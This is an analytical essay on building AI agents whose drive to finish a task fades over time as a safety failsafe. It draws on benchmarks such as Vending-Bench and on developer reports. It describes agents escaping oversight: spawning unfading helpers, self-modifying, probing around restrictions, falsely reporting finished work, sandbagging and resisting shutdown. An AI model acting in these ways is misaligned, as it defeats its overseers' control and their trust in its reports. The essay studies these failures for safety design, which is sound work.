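Suppose each day is worth at most 1 point, the half-life is a week and ε is 0.01. The possible loss doubles every week and after about ten weeks reaches 10.6 points, the most that the agent's whole future can be worth. The agent could then be acting as badly as possible by its original goal, even though its mistake was tiny by its own reckoning at the start. This can happen sooner if the discounting is stronger.

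This matters for a fading drive because the fade has to work late, when an impatient agent gives outcomes the least weight. In the hourly example, removing design B's fade would lose the agent 19 points. If its designers also made it discount everything, including effort, with a half-life of one hour, it would still stop after 9.3 hours, because the discounting shrinks clips and effort equally at any given moment. But judged from the start, removing the fade would then lose it only about 0.001 points. An agent that overlooks errors of 0.01 points might replace itself with a version that never stops.

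Tětek and colleagues found no such growth for agents that choose perfectly but have slightly wrong values, beliefs or discount factors. Such agents lose something at every step, but they have no reason to make the error worse. If the designers accidentally set the half-life at 4.4 hours, the agent would work for 10.2 hours, about an hour longer than they intended, and would keep that half-life.

These worst-case results show how badly an agent could deteriorate, but not how likely that is. They assume that the agent can make any change to itself at every step and that nobody can correct it. Designers can at least slow the deterioration by restricting the agent's access to its own program.

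### Helpers that do not fade

An agent can keep its own fade and still have a reason to start a helper that lacks one. In design B, clips made between hour 9.3 and the deadline would be worth 10.6 points, but the agent doesn't make them because the work would count as 29 points of effort. If the agent counts only its own effort, it would gain all 10.6 points by having a helper make the clips. If it must also count the helper's effort, using the helper would be as bad for the agent as doing the work itself.

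The agent would gain little from a helper that kept working after the agent's own stopping time, less than 12 points even without a deadline. The gain is the same however much the clips were worth at the start, because an agent whose clips start out worth more works longer, until an hour's clips are worth the same 2 points. But even a small gain makes starting a helper worthwhile if it takes only a minute. The agent could gain more by delegating from the beginning. Its own work earns it 27.6 points in total, whereas a helper that worked for the full 24 hours would earn it 56.8. With enough wire and machines, ten helpers would earn it ten times as much.

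So the agent has to count the effort of everything it starts as if it were its own. This is difficult to specify, as Armstrong explains in *The subagent problem is really hard*, because a limit on an agent's computing or energy doesn't automatically apply to its helpers. Even an agent that wants to switch itself off when its task is done has no reason to want its helpers to switch off too. Armstrong thinks an agent would almost always find it useful to create other agents with the same motivation.

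Armstrong also finds it almost impossible to define a helper. It might be a company, an employee or a thousand pieces of code on different computers that occasionally exchange messages. A pile of rocks with water running through it could be a work of art or a slow computer. His best suggestion is that a helper plans and reacts to events, but an agent with a reason to avoid the label could create something that falls just outside any such definition.

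In *Tackling the subagent problem*, Armstrong tries to measure how much a helper decides for itself. An AI has the goal of getting a paperclip that is behind one of a hundred doors, and opening one door seals the others forever. The AI is about to go to sleep, but it can first program a robot to open a door. Shortly after the AI goes to sleep, someone will announce where the clip is. A robot that picks a door at random has a 1% chance of getting the clip, while one that uses the announcement will get it. The difference indicates how much information the robot processes on the AI's behalf. Armstrong would place other helpers on a scale from fixed instructions to full control by the AI, though he expects the idea to fail unless something is added to it.

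If designers tried to avoid the definition by counting against the agent all the effort that results from its actions, an order for wire would include the work of miners and lorry drivers, many of whom would have worked that day anyway. The count would also include the hour that the agent's owner spends checking its plans, which would give the agent a reason to avoid being checked. If designers counted only the computing power that the agent rents, the work of a person it hired would be left out.

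Building a helper that doesn't fade may also be difficult. An exact copy of the agent will usually fade too, and in design B the copy reads the same clock and stops at the same hour. To get a helper without a fade, the agent would have to edit or train one, which might then pursue a different goal. That risk gives the agent a reason for caution, but it doesn't apply to a simple program that runs the paperclip machine, because such a program needs no goals of its own.

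The designers could instead make clips worth exactly nothing after hour 9.3. A helper could then gain the agent nothing after that time, no matter whose effort counts. But a fixed cut-off would end the work, rather than the gradual fade, and until the cut-off the agent would still gain from starting as many helpers as it could.

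## Whether training can produce a fading drive in present AI agents

In the hourly example, the designers can write down the weight on clips, w(t), and choose its half-life. Present AI agents have no such weight for designers to set. Most of them run on a large language model, which takes in a text and uses billions of numbers, called parameters, to compute how likely each possible next token (a word or part of one) is. Training adjusts the parameters until the model tends to produce what its developers want, but no single parameter is the weight on clips.

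The model acts through a loop. It writes a request to use a tool, such as running a command, and the surrounding program carries out the request, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. The loop continues until the model ends its turn. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, includes a field in each of the model's messages that marks whether the message ends the turn. An agent's persistence is therefore its learned tendency to request another tool when it could end its turn. If it has a 1% chance of ending its turn at each message, its runs will average 100 messages.

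In an agent with a fading drive, the chance of stopping would rise during the run even though work remained. But a deployed model's parameters normally stay the same during a run, and only the text changes. The drive can therefore fade only in response to something in the text, such as the time, a token count or the growing length of the conversation. Developers can try to produce that response through rewards, budgets or written instructions.

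### Rewards that fall with length

The simplest way to discourage long runs is to subtract a little from the training reward for each step. Suppose finishing a job earns 1 point, each step subtracts 0.01 points, and each step has a 4% chance of finishing the job. One more step then earns 0.04 points on average and loses 0.01, whether it is step 5 or step 500. A model that learned this perfectly would give up on jobs where the chance was below 1% per step, but its drive to continue other jobs wouldn't fade as the run went on.

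To produce a fading drive, developers also have to reduce the reward for success as the run goes on. If the reward halves every 50 steps, success is worth 0.25 points after 100 steps. A 4% chance of success is then worth 0.01 points, the same as the penalty for each step, so the best policy is to stop there. Without the penalty, the best policy would be never to stop, as in the hourly example.

Training may not teach the model this policy, though. With a 4% chance of finishing at each step, fewer than 2% of attempts last beyond 100 steps, so the model gets very little practice at leaving a job undone. In the other attempts, the falling reward mostly teaches it to be quick. If the grader doesn't notice, the model may learn to skip tests or to claim it has finished when it hasn't. Developers would have to add many jobs that take far more than 100 steps, so that the model often does better by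 stopping than by carrying on.

Even if the model learns to stop at step 100, it may stop for the wrong reason. The task might really carry less weight in its choices as the steps go by. But the model might have learned that conversations of that length usually end soon, much as a letter usually ends soon after "best wishes". Or it might stop because it recognises the kind of job that its developers added to teach it to stop. All three models would earn the same reward in training, so the developers can't tell from a good score which one they have.

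The difference matters once the agent is deployed. A model that stops because the episode looks finished will keep going while the episode looks unfinished, however long it has been running. The runs that worry people most are longer than any developers can afford to train on, so the model's behaviour in them depends on which lesson it learned.

### The agent needs a clock

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that hiding the remaining time from an agent can change what it learns to do. In one experiment, an agent on a small grid could earn 50 points by reaching one corner or 20 by reaching the opposite corner. Each move subtracted a point, staying put didn't, and the episode ended after three steps. An agent that could see the remaining time learned to go to the nearest goal if it could get there in time, and otherwise to stay where it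 was. An agent that couldn't see the time set off for the nearest goal even when it was out of reach.

Both agents had the same rewards. But for the agent without a clock, the same move from the same square sometimes led towards a goal and sometimes just ended the episode, so it learned an average of the two outcomes. The agent with the clock rested when further work wasn't worth the effort, which is, on a tiny scale, what a failsafe requires.

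In another of their examples, an agent can stay where it is and earn nothing, or jump into a trap. The jump earns 1 point, but every step in the trap subtracts 1. The best policy is to wait until the last step and then jump. Without a clock, all the steps before the jump look the same, so the agent can't learn to treat the last one differently, and the best it can do is never jump. A fade requires the same kind of learning, because the agent has to stop making clips even though nothing in the warehouse has changed.

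An agent that can see the clock also learns to exploit the deadline. When Pardo and colleagues showed the remaining time to an agent controlling a simulated hopping robot, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end. This gained some distance, and the fall that followed didn't matter because the run was over. They call this a "photo finish".

Developers often cut training episodes short for convenience, even when they want an agent that keeps going. Many learning algorithms estimate the value of a situation by moving the estimate towards

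r + g·v(s′)

where r is the reward just received, g is the discount factor and v(s′) is the estimated value of the next situation. When a task really ends, nothing follows, so the target is r alone. Pardo and colleagues argue that the second term should stay if the episode ended only because the developers cut it off. For an agent that earns 1 point per step with g = 0.99, the future is worth 100 points, so the target at the cut-off is 100 with this correction and 1 without it.

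The hopping robot trained this way on episodes of only 200 steps learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps. Training an agent on short runs therefore doesn't ensure that it will stop after a short run. Developers who want the drive to fade have to treat the falling reward as part of the task and give the agent access to a clock during and after training.

The program that runs a language model can write the time or the number of steps into the model's text. A model that has to judge how long it has been running from the length of the conversation could easily be wrong. OpenAI says ChatGPT truncates conversations too long for the model to process, keeping the newest and most relevant parts. If a program cuts the text from 200,000 tokens to 20,000 whenever it fills up, the model will never see more than 200,000 tokens, even after a month of work. A drive that faded as the visible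 text grew would partly recover at every cut.

### Budgets, and a model that wrapped up early

Developers can limit how many tokens a model generates, and OpenAI's document describes a setting for this. Like an external timer, the limit stops the model regardless of what it was about to do next. It leaves the task drive unchanged.

A budget that the model can see may affect its choices if training has rewarded it for staying within budgets of different sizes. Effort settings, which let a customer ask for quick or thorough work, rely on similar training. But a model set to low effort for a whole run does less at every stage. For the drive to fade, the budget or effort setting has to fall during the run, and even then the model may learn only to fit its work within the limit.

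One number that falls by itself is the space left in a model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes how a new model from the AI company Anthropic responded to this number in Devin, Cognition's software-engineering agent. As the window filled, the model began to summarise its progress and became more decisive about finishing tasks. When it estimated that the window was nearly full, it sometimes took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete, even with plenty of room left. It consistently underestimated the remaining space, and its wrong estimates were very precise.

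Cognition called this behavior "context anxiety". Some of the details suggest that the model still had a strong drive to finish and thought it was running out of room, even though the behavior looks like an unintended fading drive. It wrote notes for the user and for its own later use, and wrote more of them near the end of its context window. Sometimes it used more tokens on summaries than on solving the problem. An agent that no longer gave the job much weight would have little reason to save its progress like this.

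Instructions to carry on helped only when Cognition put them at both the beginning and the end of the prompt. The engineers also turned on a version with a million-token window but let the model use only 200,000 tokens, and it then behaved normally. After 190,000 tokens, a model with the ordinary 200,000-token window has 5% of its space left, while one that appears to have a million has 81%.

The early finish therefore depended on the model's estimate of its remaining space, not on how much work it had done. The drive may still have faded, because a drive that weakened as space ran out would also recover if the estimate were too high. But the case does show how easily owners can undo a fade that depends on a displayed number. Cognition gives no figures for how often the model wrapped up early, and its account covers one product, so it is better evidence that early finishes can happen than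 of how common they are.

### Written instructions and principles

An owner can also tell the agent to stop after two hours. If the agent can see a clock, it may well obey, but this gives it a deadline rather than a fading drive. An instruction to care half as much about the task every hour is harder to follow, because the model has no stored quantity to halve. Its training data includes many descriptions of tired people, so it might write like a tired worker without changing what it does.

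OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training a model to remember them kept its behaviour in line with people's intentions for longer. This forgetting could weaken an agent's restraint as easily as its drive. An agent that remembers the job but forgets its two-hour limit will run longer than its owner wanted. Something similar happened in the homeostatic experiments, where small language models kept to their targets at first and later went far past them.

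Developers can instead train written principles into a model, so that its behaviour doesn't depend on an instruction at the top of each conversation. On its Alignment Science blog, Anthropic describes training with artificial documents based on such principles, demonstrations of good answers to difficult questions, and reinforcement learning in a range of settings. All of these helped reduce misbehaviour in test scenarios that differed from the training. To train in a fading drive, developers could write documents about an AI that gradually loses interest in each task, then add demonstrations of it leaving work unfinished.

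This is probably the most promising method because its effects reach beyond the examples used in training, but they could also reach further than the developers want. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour the company wants its Claude models to have, warns that training even a narrow behaviour often changes a model's broader understanding of what it is. A model that learns always to recommend professional help, even when this isn't in the person's interest, might come to care more about protecting itself from blame than about what the person needs. Similarly, a model that learns to lose interest in its tasks might become careless about them from the start.

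### The developers' rules on stopping

OpenAI's October 2025 edition requires a model and its user to agree, before the model acts on its own, on what it may do, which side effects are acceptable and when it must ask for approval. The agreement must also include a shutdown timer. When the timer runs out, the model stops acting until someone confirms a new agreement. In one example, the model proposes to book a business trip within 24 hours for no more than $4,000.

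The same limits apply to every helper the model delegates work to, and to that helper's own helpers. The model may not start helpers, modify itself or acquire resources unless its instructions authorise this. OpenAI also asks its models to keep side effects small, and notes that even generating tokens can use the user's time and money. If a model actually weighed its work against that time and money, it would have something like the penalty on effort that a fading drive needs.

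These rules cover much of what a fading drive would have to specify, including the timer, the treatment of helpers and the conditions for starting again. But a timer doesn't weaken the drive before time runs out, so the agent can work at full strength until then. The rules also describe intended behaviour, which OpenAI acknowledges its released models don't yet fully follow.

Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement. It wants Claude to comply with a genuine request from the company to pause or stop, and to express any disagreement openly. It reasons that stopping rarely does harm and that being able to stop a model is an important safety mechanism. But it would rather Claude raise concerns before starting a task than abandon it midway, because half-finished work can do more harm than finishing or never starting. It gives the example of a surgeon, who should decline an operation they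 have doubts about rather than stop partway through.

This is a serious problem for a drive that fades over time, because the agent would stop at whatever point it had reached in its task. Anthropic also notes that the businesses using Claude often aren't watching in real time, and that some run it in automated pipelines with no human user. A failsafe is most useful in these runs, but nobody would be there to notice a half-finished job.

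### The pressure to keep going

Most of the commercial pressure is toward agents that keep working. Cognition treated the early finish as a defect and wrote forceful prompts to override it. The documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, describes a command that keeps the agent working until a condition set by the user is met. Normally Claude stops when it judges the work is done. With this command, a separate model checks the condition after every turn, and the user no longer has to prompt each turn.

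A program that keeps starting new turns could defeat a fading drive. Even if the agent's drive has fallen so low that it does only one useful step per turn, it will still finish a 50-step job in 50 turns. To prevent this, the clock would have to keep running across turns, and the agent would have to do nothing once its drive had faded.

In Anthropic's customer story *Working at the frontier* (2026), Cognition's head of research, Silas Alberti, names Claude Fable 5 as the first Claude model he would trust to run overnight. The story is on Anthropic's own website, so it isn't independent evidence of how well the model works, but it does show that customers want models that can run unattended for long periods and that developers advertise this ability.

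OpenAI's account of its long-running model is the best evidence that persistence can cause trouble. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction. This one often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways around the restriction. In one case it found a way after about an hour. OpenAI paused internal access to the model, built new tests from the incidents, trained it further and added a monitor that reviews the whole run and can pause it. In a replay of some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor.

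These incidents support the aim of a fading drive, but a slow fade would not have prevented the hour-long attempt. With a half-life of four hours, the drive would still have 84% of its original strength after an hour. To fall to a tenth in that time, it would need a half-life of about 18 minutes, which would make the agent of little use for the long mathematical research at which this model succeeded. A drive that weakened with each blocked attempt would suit the problem better. The earlier models behaved similarly in that they tended to give up at obstacles, although OpenAI attributes this to their being less persistent rather than to any safeguard.

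### A test for a real fade

Suppose developers train an agent on the hourly example, and it learns to stop after 9.3 hours. They can test whether its drive has faded by changing what the work is worth while keeping the clock and the appearance of the conversation the same. If the clips are worth more, an agent with a fading drive will work longer, but one that has learned to stop at a certain clock reading won't.

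They can also offer it a different job during the run. Suppose tidying the warehouse takes the same effort as making clips and is always worth 6 points an hour. At the start, an hour's clips are worth 10 points, so either agent should make clips. If the drive has a half-life of four hours, an hour's clips will be worth less than 6 points after about 2.9 hours, and the agent should switch to tidying. An agent whose drive stays constant until it sees its cue should keep making clips.

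| Change in the test | Agent with a fading drive | Agent that stops at a learned clock reading |
|---|---|---|
| An hour's clips are worth 20 points at the start | Stops after 13.3 hours | Stops after 9.3 hours |
| An hour's clips are worth 5 points at the start | Stops after 5.3 hours | Stops after 9.3 hours |
| Tidying for 6 points an hour is available | Switches after 2.9 hours | Makes clips until 9.3 hours |
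| After 12 hours, a one-minute message would produce clips worth 10 points at full weight | Sends the message | Does nothing |

The test has to use different values from those in training, or the agent may simply have learned a stopping time for each training value. The agent also has to know the values and to have shown in shorter runs that it takes them into account. Developers need many repetitions because a language model's choices vary from run to run. Distinguishing an agent that switches jobs in 70% of runs from one that switches in 50% takes roughly 90 runs of each agent.

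A separate set of runs should vary clock time and text length independently. The developers could fill the context window after only four hours, or clear it after nine hours without resetting the clock. If the drive depends on the clock, neither change should affect when the agent stops. If the agent stops early in the first case or carries on in the second, it is probably responding to the length of the text.

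An agent that stops on a cue is safer in the case in the table's last row, because it doesn't send the message, which might be an order for a new factory. But it stops only if the cue appears. If the cue is a nearly full context window, a program that keeps clearing the window could keep the agent working indefinitely.

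## What it costs in usefulness and what new failures it brings

A fading drive stops useful work as well as harmful work. The agent in the hourly example, whose drive halves every four hours, stops after 9.3 hours even if its owners gave it exactly the right goal, so it can't finish any job that takes longer.

### Which jobs the owners lose

The loss depends on how long a job an agent could otherwise have done. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures this as a time horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% horizon as the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model should complete half the time. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, and warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities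 are improving rapidly*, updated METR's results in November. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

These task lengths are in human hours, and METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. At five times human speed, an agent would finish a 40-hour task in eight hours, just within the 9.3-hour limit. If the task length doubled again, to 80 human hours, the agent would need 16 hours and would stop before finishing.

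Many jobs are worth something only once they are complete. Suppose a job takes L hours of the agent's time, at 2 points of effort an hour, and pays 10 points for each of those hours, all at the end. In design B, where the value of a result depends on the date it appears, the agent takes the job only if

10L × 2^(−L/4) > 2L

Dividing both sides by 10L leaves 2^(−L/4) > 0.2, so the longest job the agent will take is again 9.3 hours. In design C, the agent applies its present drive to all future results. It will start a 40-hour job because 400 points is far more than the 80 points of effort. After 11 hours, the finished job is worth only about 59 points to it, and the remaining 29 hours of effort count as 58 points. About ten minutes later, the agent gives up. Both designs B and C lose the job, but design C also wastes 11 hours of work.

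The owners can recover the 40-hour job by lengthening the half-life to a little over 17 hours. But an agent with a bad goal would then also make clips for 40 hours, and it would be willing to take small, far-reaching actions for even longer. The one-minute message that orders 10 points' worth of clips from a new factory would stay worth sending for almost six days, compared with 33 hours before. If jobs kept doubling in length every 3.6 months and agents didn't get faster, the owners would need a half-life about ten times as long within a year, and the message would stay worth sending for about two months.

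A fade would do little harm to long jobs that can be divided among agents. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand agents could each solve one. Its example of a truly long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new faults that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. A new agent would have to relearn all of that from notes.

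Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such horizons greatly overstate what agents can do. He estimates that on real work inside AI companies, agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks that take a person about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his own adjustment for unclear instructions and broken tools. If he is right, a fade over several hours would rule out hardly any of the jobs that companies can now confidently give to agents.

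But companies also use agents for tasks the agents often fail. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. In March the figures were 23% and 13%. An agent that succeeds one time in three can be well worth using if someone can check its results quickly.

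Most runs are too short for a fade to matter. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code typically works for about 45 seconds before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. At the peak in January, only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 45 minutes. With a four-hour half-life, the drive would still have 88% of its strength after 45 minutes. But the data cover interactive sessions with one product, and some people use agents far more heavily. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that agents at OpenAI now do 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day, up from half a day. A fade would mainly affect people who leave agents running for many hours, and those are the runs in which a failsafe is most useful.

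### Work left half done

Suppose the 40-hour job is to move a company's records to a new database. The agent in design C stops after moving a little over a quarter of them. Staff looking up a customer may now have to search two databases, and an order might go into the wrong one. The company would have been better off if the agent had never started.

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested language models on managing a simulated vending machine business that kept running when they stopped. Each model began with $500, paid a fee of $2 a day, ordered goods by email and had a second agent stock the machine. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, the model tried to restock before its order had arrived. When this failed, it concluded that the business was collapsing, sent out closure notices and stopped trading. It had no way to close the business, so the daily fee continued. The model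 mistook the fee for theft and wrote a report to the FBI.

The run shows how an agent can stop work without ending its obligations, although the trouble began with a misread delivery date rather than a fading drive, and the models are from early 2025. By the model's count, it had lost $24 and had $476 left. Time in the simulation passes only when the agent uses a tool, so the losses ended when it stopped using them. With a real machine, the daily fee would have continued, and $476 would have covered it for another 238 days.

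Design B gives some protection because the agent declines jobs it doesn't expect to finish, but it still has to estimate their length correctly. Suppose it takes on a job worth 80 points that it expects to take eight hours, then discovers after eight hours that it needs eight more. Finishing is now worth 5 points but would take 16 points of effort, so the agent abandons the job halfway.

A more dependable remedy is to arrange the work so that stopping is safe at any point. Database software can group changes into a single transaction, which it either completes in full or undoes. If the agent moved each customer in a separate transaction, the software would undo any unfinished move, however weak the agent's drive had become. This works only for reversible actions. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of tool requests from agents using its models are for irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer.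 At that rate, a run of a thousand requests would contain eight of them on average.

### Checking may fade before the work does

An agent whose drive is fading gives up the least rewarding parts of its task first, and checking is often one of them. Suppose the paperclip maker inspects its machine once an hour. Each inspection takes six minutes, which the agent counts as a loss of 0.2 points, and prevents spoiled clips worth half a point. After about 5.3 hours, the fading drive reduces the value of that half point to below 0.2, so the agent stops inspecting but keeps making clips for another four hours.

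An agent that writes software might stop running its tests several hours before it stops writing code. The owners would see the same output and may not notice that the agent is no longer checking it. The agent would then do its worst work just before it stops, when the owners are about to collect the results.

Designers can prevent this by giving no value to clips from an hour without an inspection. The agent then compares an hour's clips with 2.2 points of effort and stops both activities together after about 8.7 hours. Designers could instead give inspections a separate value that doesn't fade, but then the agent might keep inspecting a machine that is no longer running.

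Honesty can weaken in the same way if the agent values it only because it helps with the task. If the designers make the agent value honesty separately and keep that value fixed, the fade makes the agent less willing to cheat for the sake of its task. Suppose the agent could get 5 points' worth of extra clips by telling a supplier that it has already paid, and that it counts the lie as a loss of 3 points. It lies at the start, but after about three hours the extra clips are worth less than 3 points, so it tells the truth.

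### Unfinished work that looks finished

A fixed value for honesty may still not be enough once the agent has stopped, because a false report can save it effort. After 13.3 hours, the weight on clips is 0.1. Another four hours of clips are worth 4 points to the agent but take 8 points of effort. If it reports that the order is incomplete, its owners may tell it to finish, which would leave it 4 points worse off. They may leave it alone if it says the order is complete, so an agent that loses less than 4 points by lying would lie.

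The owners could penalise false reports, but the penalty must not fade along with the drive, and it has to be above 40 points if they check only one report in ten. It is simpler to let the agent decline further work. If it can report that it has stopped with the order incomplete, and nobody sends it back to work, it has nothing to gain from claiming that the order is complete.

An agent doesn't need a motive to produce text that looks like work. In its worst run on Vending-Bench, OpenAI's o3-mini stopped using the tool that moves the simulation to the next day and instead just wrote that it was doing so. This went on for about 1,300 messages, and someone who read only those messages would have thought the business was running.

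*Incentive-Responsive Agents* simulates agents that do better by claiming success whenever nobody checks. In the runs without verification, a third of their claims were false. The paper proposes using several independent checks. If three checks each catch half of all false claims, only one false claim in eight gets past all of them. The paper also tested two real models in 240 runs on 60 tasks, such as finding a free slot in several calendars. Their claims almost always matched the results, and at most 1.7% of runs in any condition contained a false claim of success. These tasks were short and a program could check every answer, so the test is weak evidence of how accurately an agent would report on a long job nobody has watched.

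A fade also makes it harder to notice an agent that is holding back on purpose. Researchers worry that an AI might do this, for example, to hide an ability or to avoid helping with work that conflicts with its goals. Suppose 1% of agents hold back, and that output falls late in the run for 80% of them but for only 2% of other agents. An overseer who sees this fall should raise their estimate of the chance that the agent is holding back from 1% to about 29%. If a fade makes every agent's output fall, the overseer learns nothing from the fall and the estimate should stay at 1%.

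When an agent does a job badly, overseers could check whether a faded drive explains it by giving the same job to a fresh copy. If the copy also does badly, the fade can't be the reason. If it does well, the original's drive may have faded, but the original may also have started holding back late in its run. Overseers could also compare the drop in performance with the schedule the designers intended, since an agent with a four-hour half-life shouldn't be slowing down after 20 minutes. This would catch an agent that held back carelessly, but one that knew the schedule could imitate it.

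Even without a fade, it is hard to tell why an agent has stopped. The Vending-Bench runs failed for several reasons, including misread deliveries and wrongly formatted tool requests, and Backlund and Petersson had to read the logs to find them. *AutoVend* (2026), a later benchmark in which agents run several vending sites, similarly notes that final results alone show little about why an agent succeeded or failed.

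### Could a machine get bored?

People who lose interest in their work often find other things to do. In Scientific American's *What Happens if an AI Gets Bored?*, the philosopher Andreas Elpidorou says boredom alerts an agent that its situation doesn't meet its expectations for engagement and pushes it to look for something else. Bored people have set forests on fire and stolen a tank. Elpidorou thinks self-learning machines are likely to have something like boredom, because without it they could get stuck learning the same fact over and over. He concludes that a confined superintelligence might also need entertainment, though he doesn't claim machines are bound to get bored.

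*Won't it realize that its goals are boring?*, a page in the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, responds to the hope that an AI will tire of a pointless goal. It says that an AI won't experience boredom by default, and that one that did wouldn't find the same things boring as a human. This counts against both that hope and Elpidorou's worry, but it doesn't settle what happens when designers deliberately make a drive fade.

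A fading weight on clips doesn't by itself make an agent look for something more exciting. Once the weight is low enough, the agent in the hourly example prefers doing nothing to making clips. It would need a separate motive to explore, which developers sometimes supply by rewarding agents for seeing new things. Suppose exploring its owners' computer network is worth a constant 3 points an hour to the paperclip maker and takes 2 points of effort. The agent makes clips at first, when they are worth 10 points an hour, but after about 6.9 hours they are worth less than 3, so it starts to explore. If only new things earn the reward, it will keep moving on to parts of the network it hasn't seen. Designers can avoid this by making the value of novelty fade too, or by not rewarding novelty at all.

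One Vending-Bench run looks like boredom. Gemini 2.0 Flash had concluded that its business had failed, but the program kept sending it instructions to continue. Several hundred messages later, the model begged for something to do and offered to search for cat videos or write a screenplay about a vending machine. This is weak evidence of a motive, because a language model continues the text it receives, and a bored machine is a plausible continuation of hundreds of pointless instructions.

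### Restarting the agent

The Vending-Bench program sent the same instruction whenever a model replied without using a tool. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never went back to work after closing its business, and its replies were eventually empty. Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered more than 800 messages after it had abandoned the task. It began narrating its situation as a story, and while doing so it checked an old email, found that its goods had arrived and went on to make some sales. Most people would have stopped repeating the instruction long before then, but an automatic loop can continue for as long as the owner pays for it.

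If such an instruction restores a faded drive, the owner can switch off the safeguard with a few lines of code and get far more work from the agent. An agent that needs a person's approval each working morning works about 46 hours a week, while one that restarts automatically can work 168. A company that insists on approval would therefore get little more than a quarter of the work its competitor gets from the same agent. The competitor sees the gain every week, but the harm the fade was meant to prevent may never happen, and if it does, it may fall on other people.

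In October, OpenAI's median researcher used agents that would have cost $2,400 a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. When the company asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. The question wasn't about disabling a safeguard, but people who value agents this highly are unlikely to leave them idle for long.

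A fade limits how much each agent does but not how much several do together, so people may not even need to restart their agents. At OpenAI, agents do 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher each day, or about 46 hours. Five agents that each stop after 9.3 hours could do that much, and iXBT reports that more than two-thirds of the researchers already run at least four at once.

Designers could make each automatic restart weaker than the one before. If each restart restored the drive to only 80% of its level at the start of the previous period, the agent in the hourly example would work for 9.3 hours, then 8.0, then 6.7, and it would stop for good after eight periods and about 38 hours. Only a person's approval would restore the drive to full strength. But an owner could get round this by starting a new agent and giving it the old one's notes. To prevent that, the company that runs the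 model would have to count restarts for each job, and a company that charges for use would lose revenue by enforcing the limit.

### A simulation that treats fading as a defect

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* presents contract renewal as a cure for fading effort. In its simulation, effort halved every 41.5 tasks with a fixed prompt but didn't die away when regular reviews and promotions renewed the contract. Because of how the simulator works, these results don't show that owners lose a great deal when effort fades, although they seem to.

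Effort in the simulator is a number e between 0 and 1. It adds 0.3e to the logarithm of the odds of success, so full effort raises a 50% chance to only about 57%. The agents with a fixed prompt gained nothing from effort, and by the simulator's own formula their best choice was to make none from the first task. Their mean effort was 0.0001, yet they still completed 54% of their tasks. The half-life of 41.5 tasks therefore describes the decline of a tiny amount of effort that hardly affected the results.

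The agents with reviews completed 81%, but most of the improvement didn't come from effort. They could also use a stronger model or get wider permissions when a task needed it. When the paper fixed the agents to the largest model, value per unit of cost fell by 79%. When it removed the value that agents placed on staying employed, value per unit of cost fell by 0.1%. The simulator also gave these agents an intrinsic motive to work that the others lacked. With the penalty of e²/2 for effort, that motive alone leads to an effort of 0.3, more than half of their average of 0.556.

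As the paper acknowledges, a simulation like this can show only what follows from its assumptions, not whether effort fades in a real language model or how quickly. In the test with real models, some were told that their bonus and continued employment depended on success. When the smaller model did all the tasks, its success rate was 90% without the message and 87% with it, a difference that could easily be chance. Three of the four kinds of task were so easy that there was little room for improvement, so this is only modest evidence that such a message wouldn't restore a faded drive.

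The paper also acknowledges that its remedy could lead a sufficiently capable agent to learn to protect itself. If continued operation is valuable to an agent, it loses something when it is terminated. Owners who renew a drive by promising the agent a future would restore the reason to resist shutdown that the fade is supposed to remove, and in this simulation they would have gained almost nothing from the promise.

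### Jobs that suit a fade

A fade does the least harm when a job is short or easy to resume. An agent that sorts a thousand invoices can stop after 600, and another can use a list of the finished ones to do the rest. An agent that searches a program for errors leaves behind whatever it has found. But a fade is dangerous when the job is to keep watch. OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring a model's training, one of their best results. If such an agent stops overnight without telling anyone, its owners will think the training is still being monitored.

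The pause also has some value because it gives a person a chance to review the work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models still do worse on work that requires judgement than on coding. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff didn't find any of the designs useful. An owner who would have to review such work anyway loses little if the agent pauses.

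Anthropic considers it an important kind of oversight when an agent stops on its own initiative. Claude Code stops to ask questions more than twice as often on very complex tasks as on very simple ones, and on complex tasks it does so more often than people interrupt it. Its most common reason for stopping is to offer the user a choice between approaches. These stops depend on what the model is unsure about, though Anthropic warns that they may not come at the right moments. A fade stops the agent at a set time, even if it has nothing to ask and is five minutes from finishing.

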